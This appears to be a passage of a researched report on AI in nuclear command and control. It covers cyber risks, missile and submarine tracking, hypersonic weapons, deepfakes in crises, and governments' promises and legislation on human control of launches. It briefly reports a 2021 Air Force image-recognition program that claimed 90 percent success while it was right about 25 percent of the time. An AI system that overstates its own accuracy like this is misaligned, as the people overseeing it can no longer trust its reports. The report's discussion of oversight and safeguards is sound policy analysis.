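**Cryptography.** In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had helped reveal weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to the newer standards faster, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*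 (Otto, 2026).

The companies did not mention nuclear systems. The public does not know what cryptography the military uses to protect launch orders, so the findings don't show whether launch authentication is at risk.

### AI as a defender

The same skills can help the people who protect a network. Kimball cites a 2024 news report in which the head of Strategic Command saw a role for AI in protecting American nuclear command systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists searching for cyber weaknesses among the lower-risk uses of AI that could make nuclear weapons safer. The specialists also discussed using AI to route messages, as Neuman proposed.

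Defenders have some advantages. They can study their own designs, run an AI system on a copy of the network for as long as they like, and fix the flaws it finds before anyone else finds them. An outside attacker usually has neither the designs nor such a copy. The 2013 task force complained that nobody had tested nuclear systems from end to end, partly because experts were scarce, and AI could make such tests much cheaper.

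Finding a weakness takes less time than repairing it. Engineers have to test any change to a nuclear system carefully, since a faulty repair could block a valid order. If an AI system found 200 weaknesses in a week and the engineers could safely repair five a month, they would need more than three years to finish. The list of weaknesses would also be valuable to spies. Defenders would still be better off with the list, because it would help them decide what to repair first.

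If an AI tool that watches a live network for intruders wrongly reported an intrusion during a crisis, it could create the doubt about the forces that defenders want to avoid. Its operators would need to know how often it raises false alarms and have a second way to check each alarm. The Federation of American Scientists recommends special testing for AI in nuclear systems, including tests of how it performs when someone is trying to fool it. It also recommends limits to stop a low-risk tool from gradually taking on more sensitive work. A program that looks for intruders should not end up advising on who sent them or how to respond.

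### Old equipment, new networks and shared satellites

Old analogue equipment has some protection from online intruders, but Hays writes that connecting it to newer digital parts adds risk. If so, the riskiest period may be the middle of the current modernisation, when old and new equipment have to work together.

Keeping the old equipment forever isn't safe either, because it breaks down and the people who understand it retire. The Defense Science Board also warned that the military cannot promptly update many of its old systems, and wanted them separated from its main networks. Separation is a good but imperfect defence, as the Pentagon learned in 2008 when an intruder seriously compromised its classified networks. New equipment can include protections that the designers of the old equipment never considered, if buyers insist on them.

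Federal News Network reported that the board later advised that new nuclear weapon systems should not be "networked by default". How connected a system is seems a better test of its safety than its age. A modern radio with one job and few connections may be safer than an old computer that engineers have linked to a dozen new ones.

Satellites present a similar choice. Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, notes that the military developed its space-based nuclear command systems to be highly classified and under national control, and argues that mixing them with other systems endangers space infrastructure more widely. A commercial satellite may serve banks, ships and an army in the field. If it also carried nuclear messages, an enemy that interfered with it to slow the army might appear to be attacking the nuclear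 forces, and a nuclear confrontation could disrupt civilian services.

The argument for sharing is that hundreds of satellites are much harder for an enemy to disable than a handful. But more routes help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose an order could travel by five independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of failing. All five would fail about once in 3,100 attempts. If all five relied on one piece of software with a 1 percent chance of failing, the order would be lost about once in 100 attempts. These numbers are only illustrative, but for the same reason, a sixth commercial route may add less safety than one simple route that shares nothing with the rest.

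Military planning is partly moving toward closer integration of nuclear and conventional forces. In 2013 the task force recommended separating the forces that most needed protection from cyber attack from the rest, with no aircraft assigned to missions in both groups. It gave the B-52 bomber's combined nuclear and conventional role as an example of what to avoid. In October 2024, according to Kimball, the head of Strategic Command praised AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Integration could give commanders a fuller picture and more ways to signal their intentions to an adversary. It would also make an intrusion into a conventional network more likely to be mistaken for an attack on nuclear systems.

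## How AI outside the command system changes the decision

Even if a president kept AI out of every nuclear network, its use elsewhere could create pressures that change what the president is willing to order. A rival might use it to search for hidden missiles and submarines, or to help build weapons that leave less time to respond. Someone might also use it to fabricate a video that makes war look closer than it is.

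### Why doubt about survival is dangerous

Nikita Lalwani, an analyst of nuclear deterrence, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that deterrence depends less on the number of warheads than on a secure second-strike capability. A first strike would be suicidal if the victim could still inflict unacceptable damage. That capability rests mainly on submarines and, in Russia and China, also on missiles carried on large trucks. If a rival seemed able to track these submarines and trucks, a government might expect to lose them all. *Against racing to AGI* warns that even the impression of such an ability could push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert.

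A state in that position could plan to launch earlier. Suppose a leader thinks that launching on a false alarm would be nine times as bad as losing the silo-based missiles to a real attack. If those were the only outcomes that mattered, the leader should launch only when more than 90 percent sure that the attack was real. If the leader then stopped trusting the submarines to survive, and losing the silo-based missiles came to seem three times as bad as before, the threshold would fall to 75 percent. The numbers are illustrative, and real decisions are less precise, but weaker evidence can justify a launch when a leader has less trust in the surviving forces.

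The state could also disperse its weapons. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack could destroy them without the attacker having to track them. Moving the launchers onto roads and into shelters protects them, but a rival's analysts may see this as preparation for war.

States can also offset better tracking by building more weapons, which is why *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, predicts arms races. Klare and Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), suggest a state might add warheads to the missiles it could launch on warning. Its arsenal would then be larger and quicker to use.

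Fear of a first strike has affected nuclear forces before. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American nuclear attack, and links bias in such assessments to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise. The episode shows that a government may act on such a fear, but not what better tracking would do.

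### Why tracking remains hard

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker would have to see it, recognise it and hit it before it moved. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) found serious obstacles at each step.

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have about 30 percent of the time over land. In a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases, all four were visible at once less than 1 percent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, and radar satellites have become cheaper. Each additional satellite of an earlier, large military design would have cost about $1 billion, while companies now build small ones for $5 million to $10 million.

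That saving is smaller than it looks, because each small satellite can image only about a hundredth as much area per orbit as a large one. A hundred small satellites would cost $500 million to $1 billion and cover about as much ground as one large satellite. Fetter and Sankaran still think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage.

Software would then have to pick out the launchers from ordinary traffic. If it mistook 1 in 10,000 other vehicles for a launcher, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This estimate implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, so the actual number of false targets would depend on how much of the country the launchers might be in. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, whose argument War on the Rocks summarises, add that software would have few images of real launchers to learn from.

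In 2021, an experimental US Air Force image-recognition program worked well under the conditions it had trained for. When testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles, it was right only about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent success. Image recognition has improved since then, but an attacker still could not collect training examples of how an enemy would hide its launchers in a nuclear war.

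Methods of hiding missiles are improving too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked like an ordinary lorry. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to help defenders create decoy radio transmissions that are hard to distinguish from real ones.

Even a correct location soon goes out of date. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new information after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

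Submarines are even harder to find. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres, about four-fifths of the world's oceans, while staying within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a reliable magnetic sensor with a range of 5 kilometres. To scan the whole area once a day, about 10,000 drones carrying these sensors would have to fly continuously, which is comparable to the number of commercial aircraft in the air at any moment. The sensors might be more useful in narrow straits.

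An attacker would also need to destroy nearly everything. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all, assuming the failures were independent. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could deter an attack. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* adds that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target, so an attacker could hardly ever be confident enough to try.

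### Could AI make the search affordable?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to a disarming strike are financial. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%. A defender whose interceptors cost $10 million each would lose a spending contest against missiles that cost $1 million each, but would win it if each interceptor cost $100,000. A country with a large lead in AI could therefore afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors on a scale its rival could not match.

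This is a reasonable answer to an estimate of 10,000 drones, but a weaker answer to physical limits. Pimpale cites research in which radar satellites detect the wakes of moving submarines under certain conditions, but Fetter and Sankaran say that a submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable surface waves. Pimpale also suggests satellites that search with lasers, though these would need clear weather. Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could follow a submarine consistently.

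The argument also holds only if one country stays far ahead in AI for years. *Against racing to AGI* casts doubt on such a long lead, partly because AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. A rival with similar AI could also use it to make hiding easier.

### Are governments already reacting?

Governments are interested in tracking mobile missiles and submarines. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes an American research effort to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. FPRI reported in 2020 that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles. According to SIPRI, India's official statements mention AI-enabled uncrewed systems for anti-submarine warfare, though in a conventional role.

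The evidence that AI has changed nuclear forces is much weaker. Russia and China complained in 2022 about American missile defences and precise non-nuclear weapons that could be used in "disarming strikes", so they worry about losing their forces. RAND (2020) sees a similar worry in Russia's plan for Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could cross an ocean to retaliate after an American attack. But missile defences alone could explain much of this behaviour. Kimball notes that China is expanding its arsenal and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, expired in 2026, but neither is evidence that AI caused an arms race.

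Singer thinks AI makes arms racing worse because leaders expect the winner to take everything. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, but Singer doubts leaders would accept being that far behind in AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, also says that leaders' difficulty in judging how AI affects the military balance creates nuclear risk.

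Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that combat in Ukraine has sped up the development and spread of military AI, and that war has historically been much more likely between established rivals in an arms race. However, they also cite Paul Scharre's argument that military spending on AI is well below the level typical of an arms race, and that AI is a general technology rather than a weapon that states can count. Drones in Ukraine may also have favoured defenders, which would make attacking first less attractive.

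Government Executive (2018) reported on RAND workshops where specialists in AI and nuclear security concluded that better targeting could lead a rival to reconsider how many weapons it needed, or even whether to strike first. This is expert judgement, and the evidence would be stronger if a state changed its patrols, alert levels or warhead numbers soon after a rival demonstrated better tracking, and internal documents gave the tracking as the reason. Without the documents, outsiders could not rule out missile defence, domestic politics or an expansion already under way as the cause.

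### Do hypersonic weapons leave only minutes?

Singer writes that hypersonic weapons, which travel through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, cut the time for a nuclear decision from about 15–30 minutes to less than 10. He is referring to glide vehicles, which ride into space on a ballistic missile, re-enter the atmosphere early and then manoeuvre towards their targets.

The top of his starting range is too high, because 30 minutes is about a missile's whole flight time.

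Glide vehicles do not arrive much sooner than ballistic missiles. Fetter and Sankaran cite estimates that a glide vehicle would take 28 minutes to travel 8,500 kilometres, compared with 31 for a ballistic missile on its usual path. Over 6,000 kilometres, the times are 19 and 25 minutes. A ballistic missile on a lower, flatter path would arrive two to four minutes before a glide vehicle, and states have had to consider such an attack for decades.

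The larger difference is in radar detection. A ballistic warhead rises high into space, where radar can detect it from far away, but a glide vehicle stays much lower. The table shows an attack from a Russian missile base on the American base at Minot, North Dakota, which is the most favourable case for the radars. The times follow from Fetter and Sankaran's figures and their estimate that the president must order a launch at least nine minutes before the warhead arrives.

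| Minutes after launch | Ballistic missile | Glide vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the weapon | 8 | 17 |
| Latest time to order American missiles to launch | 22 | 19 |
| Weapon arrives | 31 | 28 |

A president who waited for radar confirmation would have 2 minutes left instead of 14. But infrared satellites would detect both launches and could follow the hot glide vehicle through the atmosphere. The president's time after the satellite warning would shrink by only 3 minutes. Singer's "single digits" is therefore right for the time after radar confirmation, but not for the total warning time.

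Russia would need hundreds of these weapons to threaten most of America's 400 missile silos. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States could then accept two separate infrared detections, one of the launch and one of the glide, in place of radar. This would restore most of the lost time but weaken a safeguard, because two infrared systems are more likely to share an error than a satellite and a radar are.

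Glide vehicles also conceal their targets for longer. A country might mistake a limited strike for an attack on its leaders, though uncertainty about the target could equally lead it to wait. Fetter and Sankaran expect glide vehicles to make deterrence more stable, because the vehicles can evade American missile defences and so give Russia and China more confidence that they could retaliate.

AI may improve the steering of warheads, as Singer says, but it did not create the problem. The United States developed manoeuvring warheads in the 1970s and deployed one in the 1980s.

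These times are all calculated, and no leader has had to respond to such an attack. The clearest signs of real pressure would be a large force of intercontinental glide vehicles, followed by a government dropping its requirement for radar confirmation or giving officers advance authority to launch.

AI has more clearly accelerated conventional war. Singer reports that American forces used AI to analyse targets and struck more than 10,000 in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war cannot show how a nuclear-armed government would respond to losing its forces at that rate.

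### Fabricated evidence in a crisis

False information can reach a leader through television, social media or an adviser's phone. According to a summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Herbert Lin has described three hypothetical ways AI could make this more dangerous. It could distort how people see a crisis, contaminate intelligence, or confuse the signals that nuclear powers use to show each other their intentions. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises a similar warning by Erin Dumbacher, who fears that convincing fakes and automated early warning could together cause a fatal mistake.

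Real cases of disinformation in nuclear crises show less than these scenarios describe. In October 2022, Russia falsely accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin that President Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation, and that the campaign risked a war between Russia and NATO. No such war followed. The Russian government spread the false story itself, so the danger did not depend on its leaders believing it.

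During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, false reports claimed that Pakistani cities and military assets had been destroyed and soldiers captured. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that AI-generated half-truths clouded the conflict but that the early claims were quickly exposed as disinformation. A correction that is quick by journalistic standards may be soon enough in a crisis that lasts for days, but it could still come too late for a launch decision that takes minutes.

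Singer describes American and Pakistani leaders who reacted to AI-generated images, which shows that fabrications can reach the top of a government. He does not describe any effect on military orders. None of these cases shows that a fabricated image or statement changed a nuclear force's alert level.

Much of the research that Kempkey and colleagues cite concerns the effects of disinformation within populations, and they present its effect on relations between great powers as a hypothesis. They also cite a finding that 75 percent of UN peacekeepers say disinformation affects their safety. This shows how common disinformation is in conflict zones, but not how it affects the people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

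A fabricated video of a missile launch would be fairly easy to check, because satellites would have detected no heat. A fabricated speech or order attributed to an enemy leader would be more dangerous, since no sensor can measure intentions. A call between the two leaders might settle the matter if each trusted the other's denial. Kempkey and colleagues also point to Content Credentials, a standard that helps people verify the origin of an image or video. It could help confirm a genuine statement, but a missing credential would not prove that a statement was fake. Leaders who had learned to distrust recordings might dismiss a real offer to stand down.

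The best evidence of this danger would be a dated official record showing when a fabrication reached decision-makers, which of them believed it, and which orders changed before anyone corrected it. Governments could also test for the danger in crisis exercises by giving only some teams a fabricated statement from the enemy's leader. They could then compare how often teams with and without the statement raised their nuclear alert level, and measure how long the teams that received it took to lower the level after learning the truth.

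## What governments have promised about human control

Governments have responded to the risks of AI in nuclear command mainly by promising to keep humans in control of the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states and lists none from Israel or North Korea. The seven statements sound similar but cover different steps. Some concern only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover carrying out the order, or the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand.

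### Informing and executing

The United States, Britain and France made the most detailed promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to maintain human control of, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Two months earlier, Britain had promised only to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems.

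The word "informing" makes the joint promise unusually broad, but the word "critical" narrows it. Governments have not agreed on which actions are critical. For example, if an analyst uses AI to condense forty intelligence reports into one page, a government could call that either a critical step or routine office work.

The Biden administration put nearly the same words into its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, promising a human in the loop for all critical actions. The Trump administration reworded the promise in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, committing to a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Dropping "critical" could make the promise wider, but the new text also drops the reference to all actions, so one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association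 treats the new text as a reaffirmation, which is probably how the administration meant it. Two administrations with very different views on AI made the same basic promise, which is a better sign that it will last than the exact wording is.

None of these texts limits how much AI a government may use. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. This use of AI is compatible with the American promise as long as people stay involved.

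### The decision alone

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only statement on the fact sheet that two rivals made together, but it covers much less than the joint paper of 2022. It would still hold if software did everything up to the decision and a person then chose to launch. It also does not mention how the forces carry out the order.

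China added a broader but vaguer statement in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. It called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. Responsibility is a weak safeguard on its own, since a leader could accept responsibility for a machine that launches automatically. Human control is a stronger requirement, but the sentence does not define "relevant" or "control".

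Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that it ensures that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by its highest leaders. This statement is closer to a pledge than its earlier ones were, but it does not expressly rule out an automatic launch. A Russian official could argue that a leader who switched on a system like Perimeter had already played the decisive role. The fact sheet relies on an unofficial machine translation, so the exact wording is uncertain.

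Russia also objects to much of the vocabulary that other governments use. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control over AI weapons was an important constraint, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

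Pakistan has also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", a document from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI that repeats the "informing and executing" wording, as have the United States, Britain and France. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". His wording could cover decisions short of launching, such as putting warheads on missiles, though the sentence does not list them. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), the Indian think tank ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command system in the short to medium term.

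### What American law already requires

The United States has also made it policy by law that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The provision is section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The House approved the act by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, and President Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*.

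The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* lists three things to protect: how the weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action presumably means someone must do something, such as turn a key, before a launch can go ahead, so a human on the loop, who only supervises the system and can step in to stop it, would not be enough.

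In Section 1638, Congress also expressed the view that AI could help secure communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve computer models of the weapons, provided that the military takes care not to make its most important systems easier to compromise. The section therefore encourages the use of AI in some of the work that informs the president, without requiring a human at each step.

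Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, describes it more generously in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying that the law keeps final authorisation firmly under human control. The law does assume that the president makes the decision, but the human action it protects comes afterwards, when the forces carry out the decision.

### The UN resolution and the nine states that opposed it

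On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico had put forward the draft (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, library record, 2025).

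In the final text of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. The demand covers the whole of these systems, with or without AI, and not just the final decision. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies and doctrines that affirm and implement the principle that systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asks these states to report voluntarily on their measures, as far as national security allows.

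The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents, which included Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as well as six nuclear-armed states. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarised the reasons they gave:

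| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the issue among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Not reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the states that opposed it |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omitted risks outside nuclear command and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and disclose information |
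| India | Abstained | Not reported |

Britain and France voted against a resolution that quotes their own promise. Their complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and not more accurate warning of an attack. RSIS suspects that the nuclear-armed states also wanted to stop the resolution from creating expectations about how states should behave, which it could do even without legal force. ORF likewise thinks the opponents wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain them.

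The vote suggests that these governments want to decide for themselves what human control means and how much to disclose about it. This matters because the 2022 promise is broad enough to allow many interpretations. The vote is poor evidence that any of these governments wants a machine to make the launch decision.

The United States also voted against a general resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted 167 to 5 on the same day. It had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but this time it warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. The resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

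All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have helped pay for a new UN centre on AI, peace and security. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the centre's parent institute planned to open a forum on military AI in October 2026. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said that AI was entering so many areas, including early warning, that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". This uncertainty also makes it hard to tell when a government has broken a promise to stay in control.

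Resolution 80/23 put nuclear command and AI back on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but it is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on a successor. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

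### A proposed American ban

The US Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a stricter rule than Section 1638. Its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, finished in June 2026, would prohibit the military from using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, sought such a ban. The 2026 language also came largely from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

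Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. That is a fair summary of the draft's purpose, but its wording covers only the decision to launch. If a president ordered a strike and software then launched the missiles without any crew, a lawyer could argue that the ban did not apply because the software had carried out a decision without making one.

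Another Senate bill would cover that case. According to CongressDocket's summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would bar the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. It is unclear whether a ban on execution alone would also cover the software General Neuman wants, which would only choose the route by which an order reaches the crews.

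Neither ban would stop AI from recommending a strike or choosing its targets. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, dated 2 June 2026, would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee left the targeting ban out of its draft.

The section on oversight in Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), takes a less absolute approach. It classes AI that selects nuclear targets, or that executes a launch, as a "high-consequence" application. Before the military could use such an application in operations, an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had met a list of requirements, as appropriate to the application. These include:

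- realistic tests, where feasible against someone trying to defeat the system;
- a written account of its known limits and the ways it can fail;
- clear procedures for operators to override it or switch it off;
- a fallback if it stops working properly;
- logs that investigators can examine afterwards.

The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees of Congress at least 15 days before it first used a new category of such AI. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. On its own, this section would allow AI to select nuclear targets once a senior official approved, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the bill as a ban.

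The bill's definition of high-consequence AI also mentions nuclear command, control and communications in general, so the rules could extend to warning and advice. However, the only nuclear uses that the Pentagon must put in this class are target selection and launch. The secretary of defense would decide whether to add most other nuclear uses.

**Status of the 2027 act.** The ban had not become law by October 2026, the date of the most recent accounts. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a motion on 27 July for the Senate to begin considering its bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military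 Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong AI safeguards in the final act. The ban will take effect only if both chambers agree on a text that contains it and the act becomes law. Congress passed the 2025 act in mid-December, so a decision that late would be normal.

### What binds, and what anyone can check

None of the international promises legally binds a nuclear-armed state. The NPT is a binding treaty, but the papers and reports that governments submit to its conferences only describe their policies. RSIS confirms that resolution 80/23 is not legally binding. The treaty banning nuclear weapons binds its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

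Section 1638 is law, but half is a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion, and the other half states a policy. It contains no explicit prohibition, penalty or reporting requirement. The committee's ban would be much firmer because it would forbid something specific. A later Congress could still repeal it, and it would apply only to the United States.

Foreign governments cannot check these promises, because none of the statements provides for inspections and outsiders cannot see changes in software. ORF writes that states without nuclear weapons see this as a danger in itself, because each nuclear power may assume that the others have integrated more AI than they admit.

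Checks within a country are more realistic. American auditors and members of Congress with the right clearances can examine classified systems. The committee's draft would require AI and autonomous weapon systems to record how they selected targets, and would create a database of failures and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these systems work against a capable enemy. But the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make thorough testing harder.

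An unenforceable promise may still have some effect. An American officer who thought that a new system left too little time for human judgment could cite the president's policy in an argument with its designers. The Russian and Chinese statements would be harder to use this way, because they are so general that almost any design with a person in it would comply.

### The routes that stay open

The table compares what the texts require at three stages of a launch. The comparison is based on their literal wording and includes the Senate committee's ban as if it were law.

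| Text | Warnings and advice | The decision to launch | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Human involved in critical actions | Human control | Human involved in critical actions |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human in the loop | President decides | Human in the loop |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| Section 1638, 2024 | AI welcome, with care | Assumes that the president decides | Positive human action |
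| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | "Decisive" human role | Unclear |
| China, 2025 | Not covered | "Ultimate" human responsibility | Human control of "relevant" weapons |
| India, 2026 | Not covered | Human control | Unclear |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight | No autonomous decisions by AI systems | Human control and oversight |
| Senate committee's ban, proposed | Not covered | No AI | Unclear |

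If a government promises only that a human will decide to launch, a leader could switch on an automatic system in advance and call that the human decision. The "executing" wording deals with this better because it also requires someone to be involved when the missiles are launched. Section 1638 does too, but it covers only AI, and a dead hand that ran on fixed rules, as Perimeter apparently did, might not count as AI.

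False warnings and bad advice remain possible under every text in the table. The 2022 promise and resolution 80/23 cover the warning and advice stages but require only that people stay involved or in control. They set no minimum time for checking and no standard of accuracy, and they do not entitle a president to know which parts of a briefing came from a machine. A government could therefore keep the broadest of these promises and still launch because several people approved an AI system's mistake.

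The promises also cover only what a state does with its own nuclear command system. None forbids a government from using AI to break into a rival's command network, track its submarines or fabricate a speech by its leader. ABC News mentions a September 2026 proposal for an AI safety alert system between the United States and China. The system might help the two governments warn each other of an AI incident that threatened national security, but it would not commit either of them to stop searching for the other's missiles.

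## Proposals for making human control effective

A government can promise to keep humans in control without deciding what they must know or how long they must have to think. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes that, at a minimum, leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Some proposals for moving closer to this standard would change the AI systems, while others would change how leaders decide or what rival states tell each other.

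### Functions closed to AI

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems so that a human must approve any step towards nuclear use before it happens. For example, AI that helps with early warning would stay physically disconnected from the systems that launch missiles. Malfunctioning software cannot send a launch order over a network it isn't connected to, and engineers can check that two systems are disconnected more easily than they can predict what a model will do. Kimball would also bar AI from selecting nuclear targets, in war plans or during a nuclear conflict.

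Other proposals would bar AI from fewer functions. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* singles out automated retaliation as highly risky. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 meeting wanted AI companies to set their own red lines against putting their systems in charge of a launch. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, run with the Arms Control Association and a laboratory at Berkeley, is preparing a longer list of possible safeguards.

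The usual objection to bans is that they would mean giving up useful tools. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and proposes dividing nuclear systems into separate steps and assessing the risk of each. Kimball's list fits this approach fairly well, since it covers particular functions and leaves out maintenance and much else. Its main drawback is the ban on target selection, which would rule out the software that Ford hopes could spare civilians. A compromise would allow AI to help with plans in peacetime, when lawyers and planners have months to check its work, but not with options drafted in a crisis.

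Physical disconnection between systems also leaves a gap, because an officer can still read a mistaken warning on one screen and report it to the president.

### Warning, testing and records

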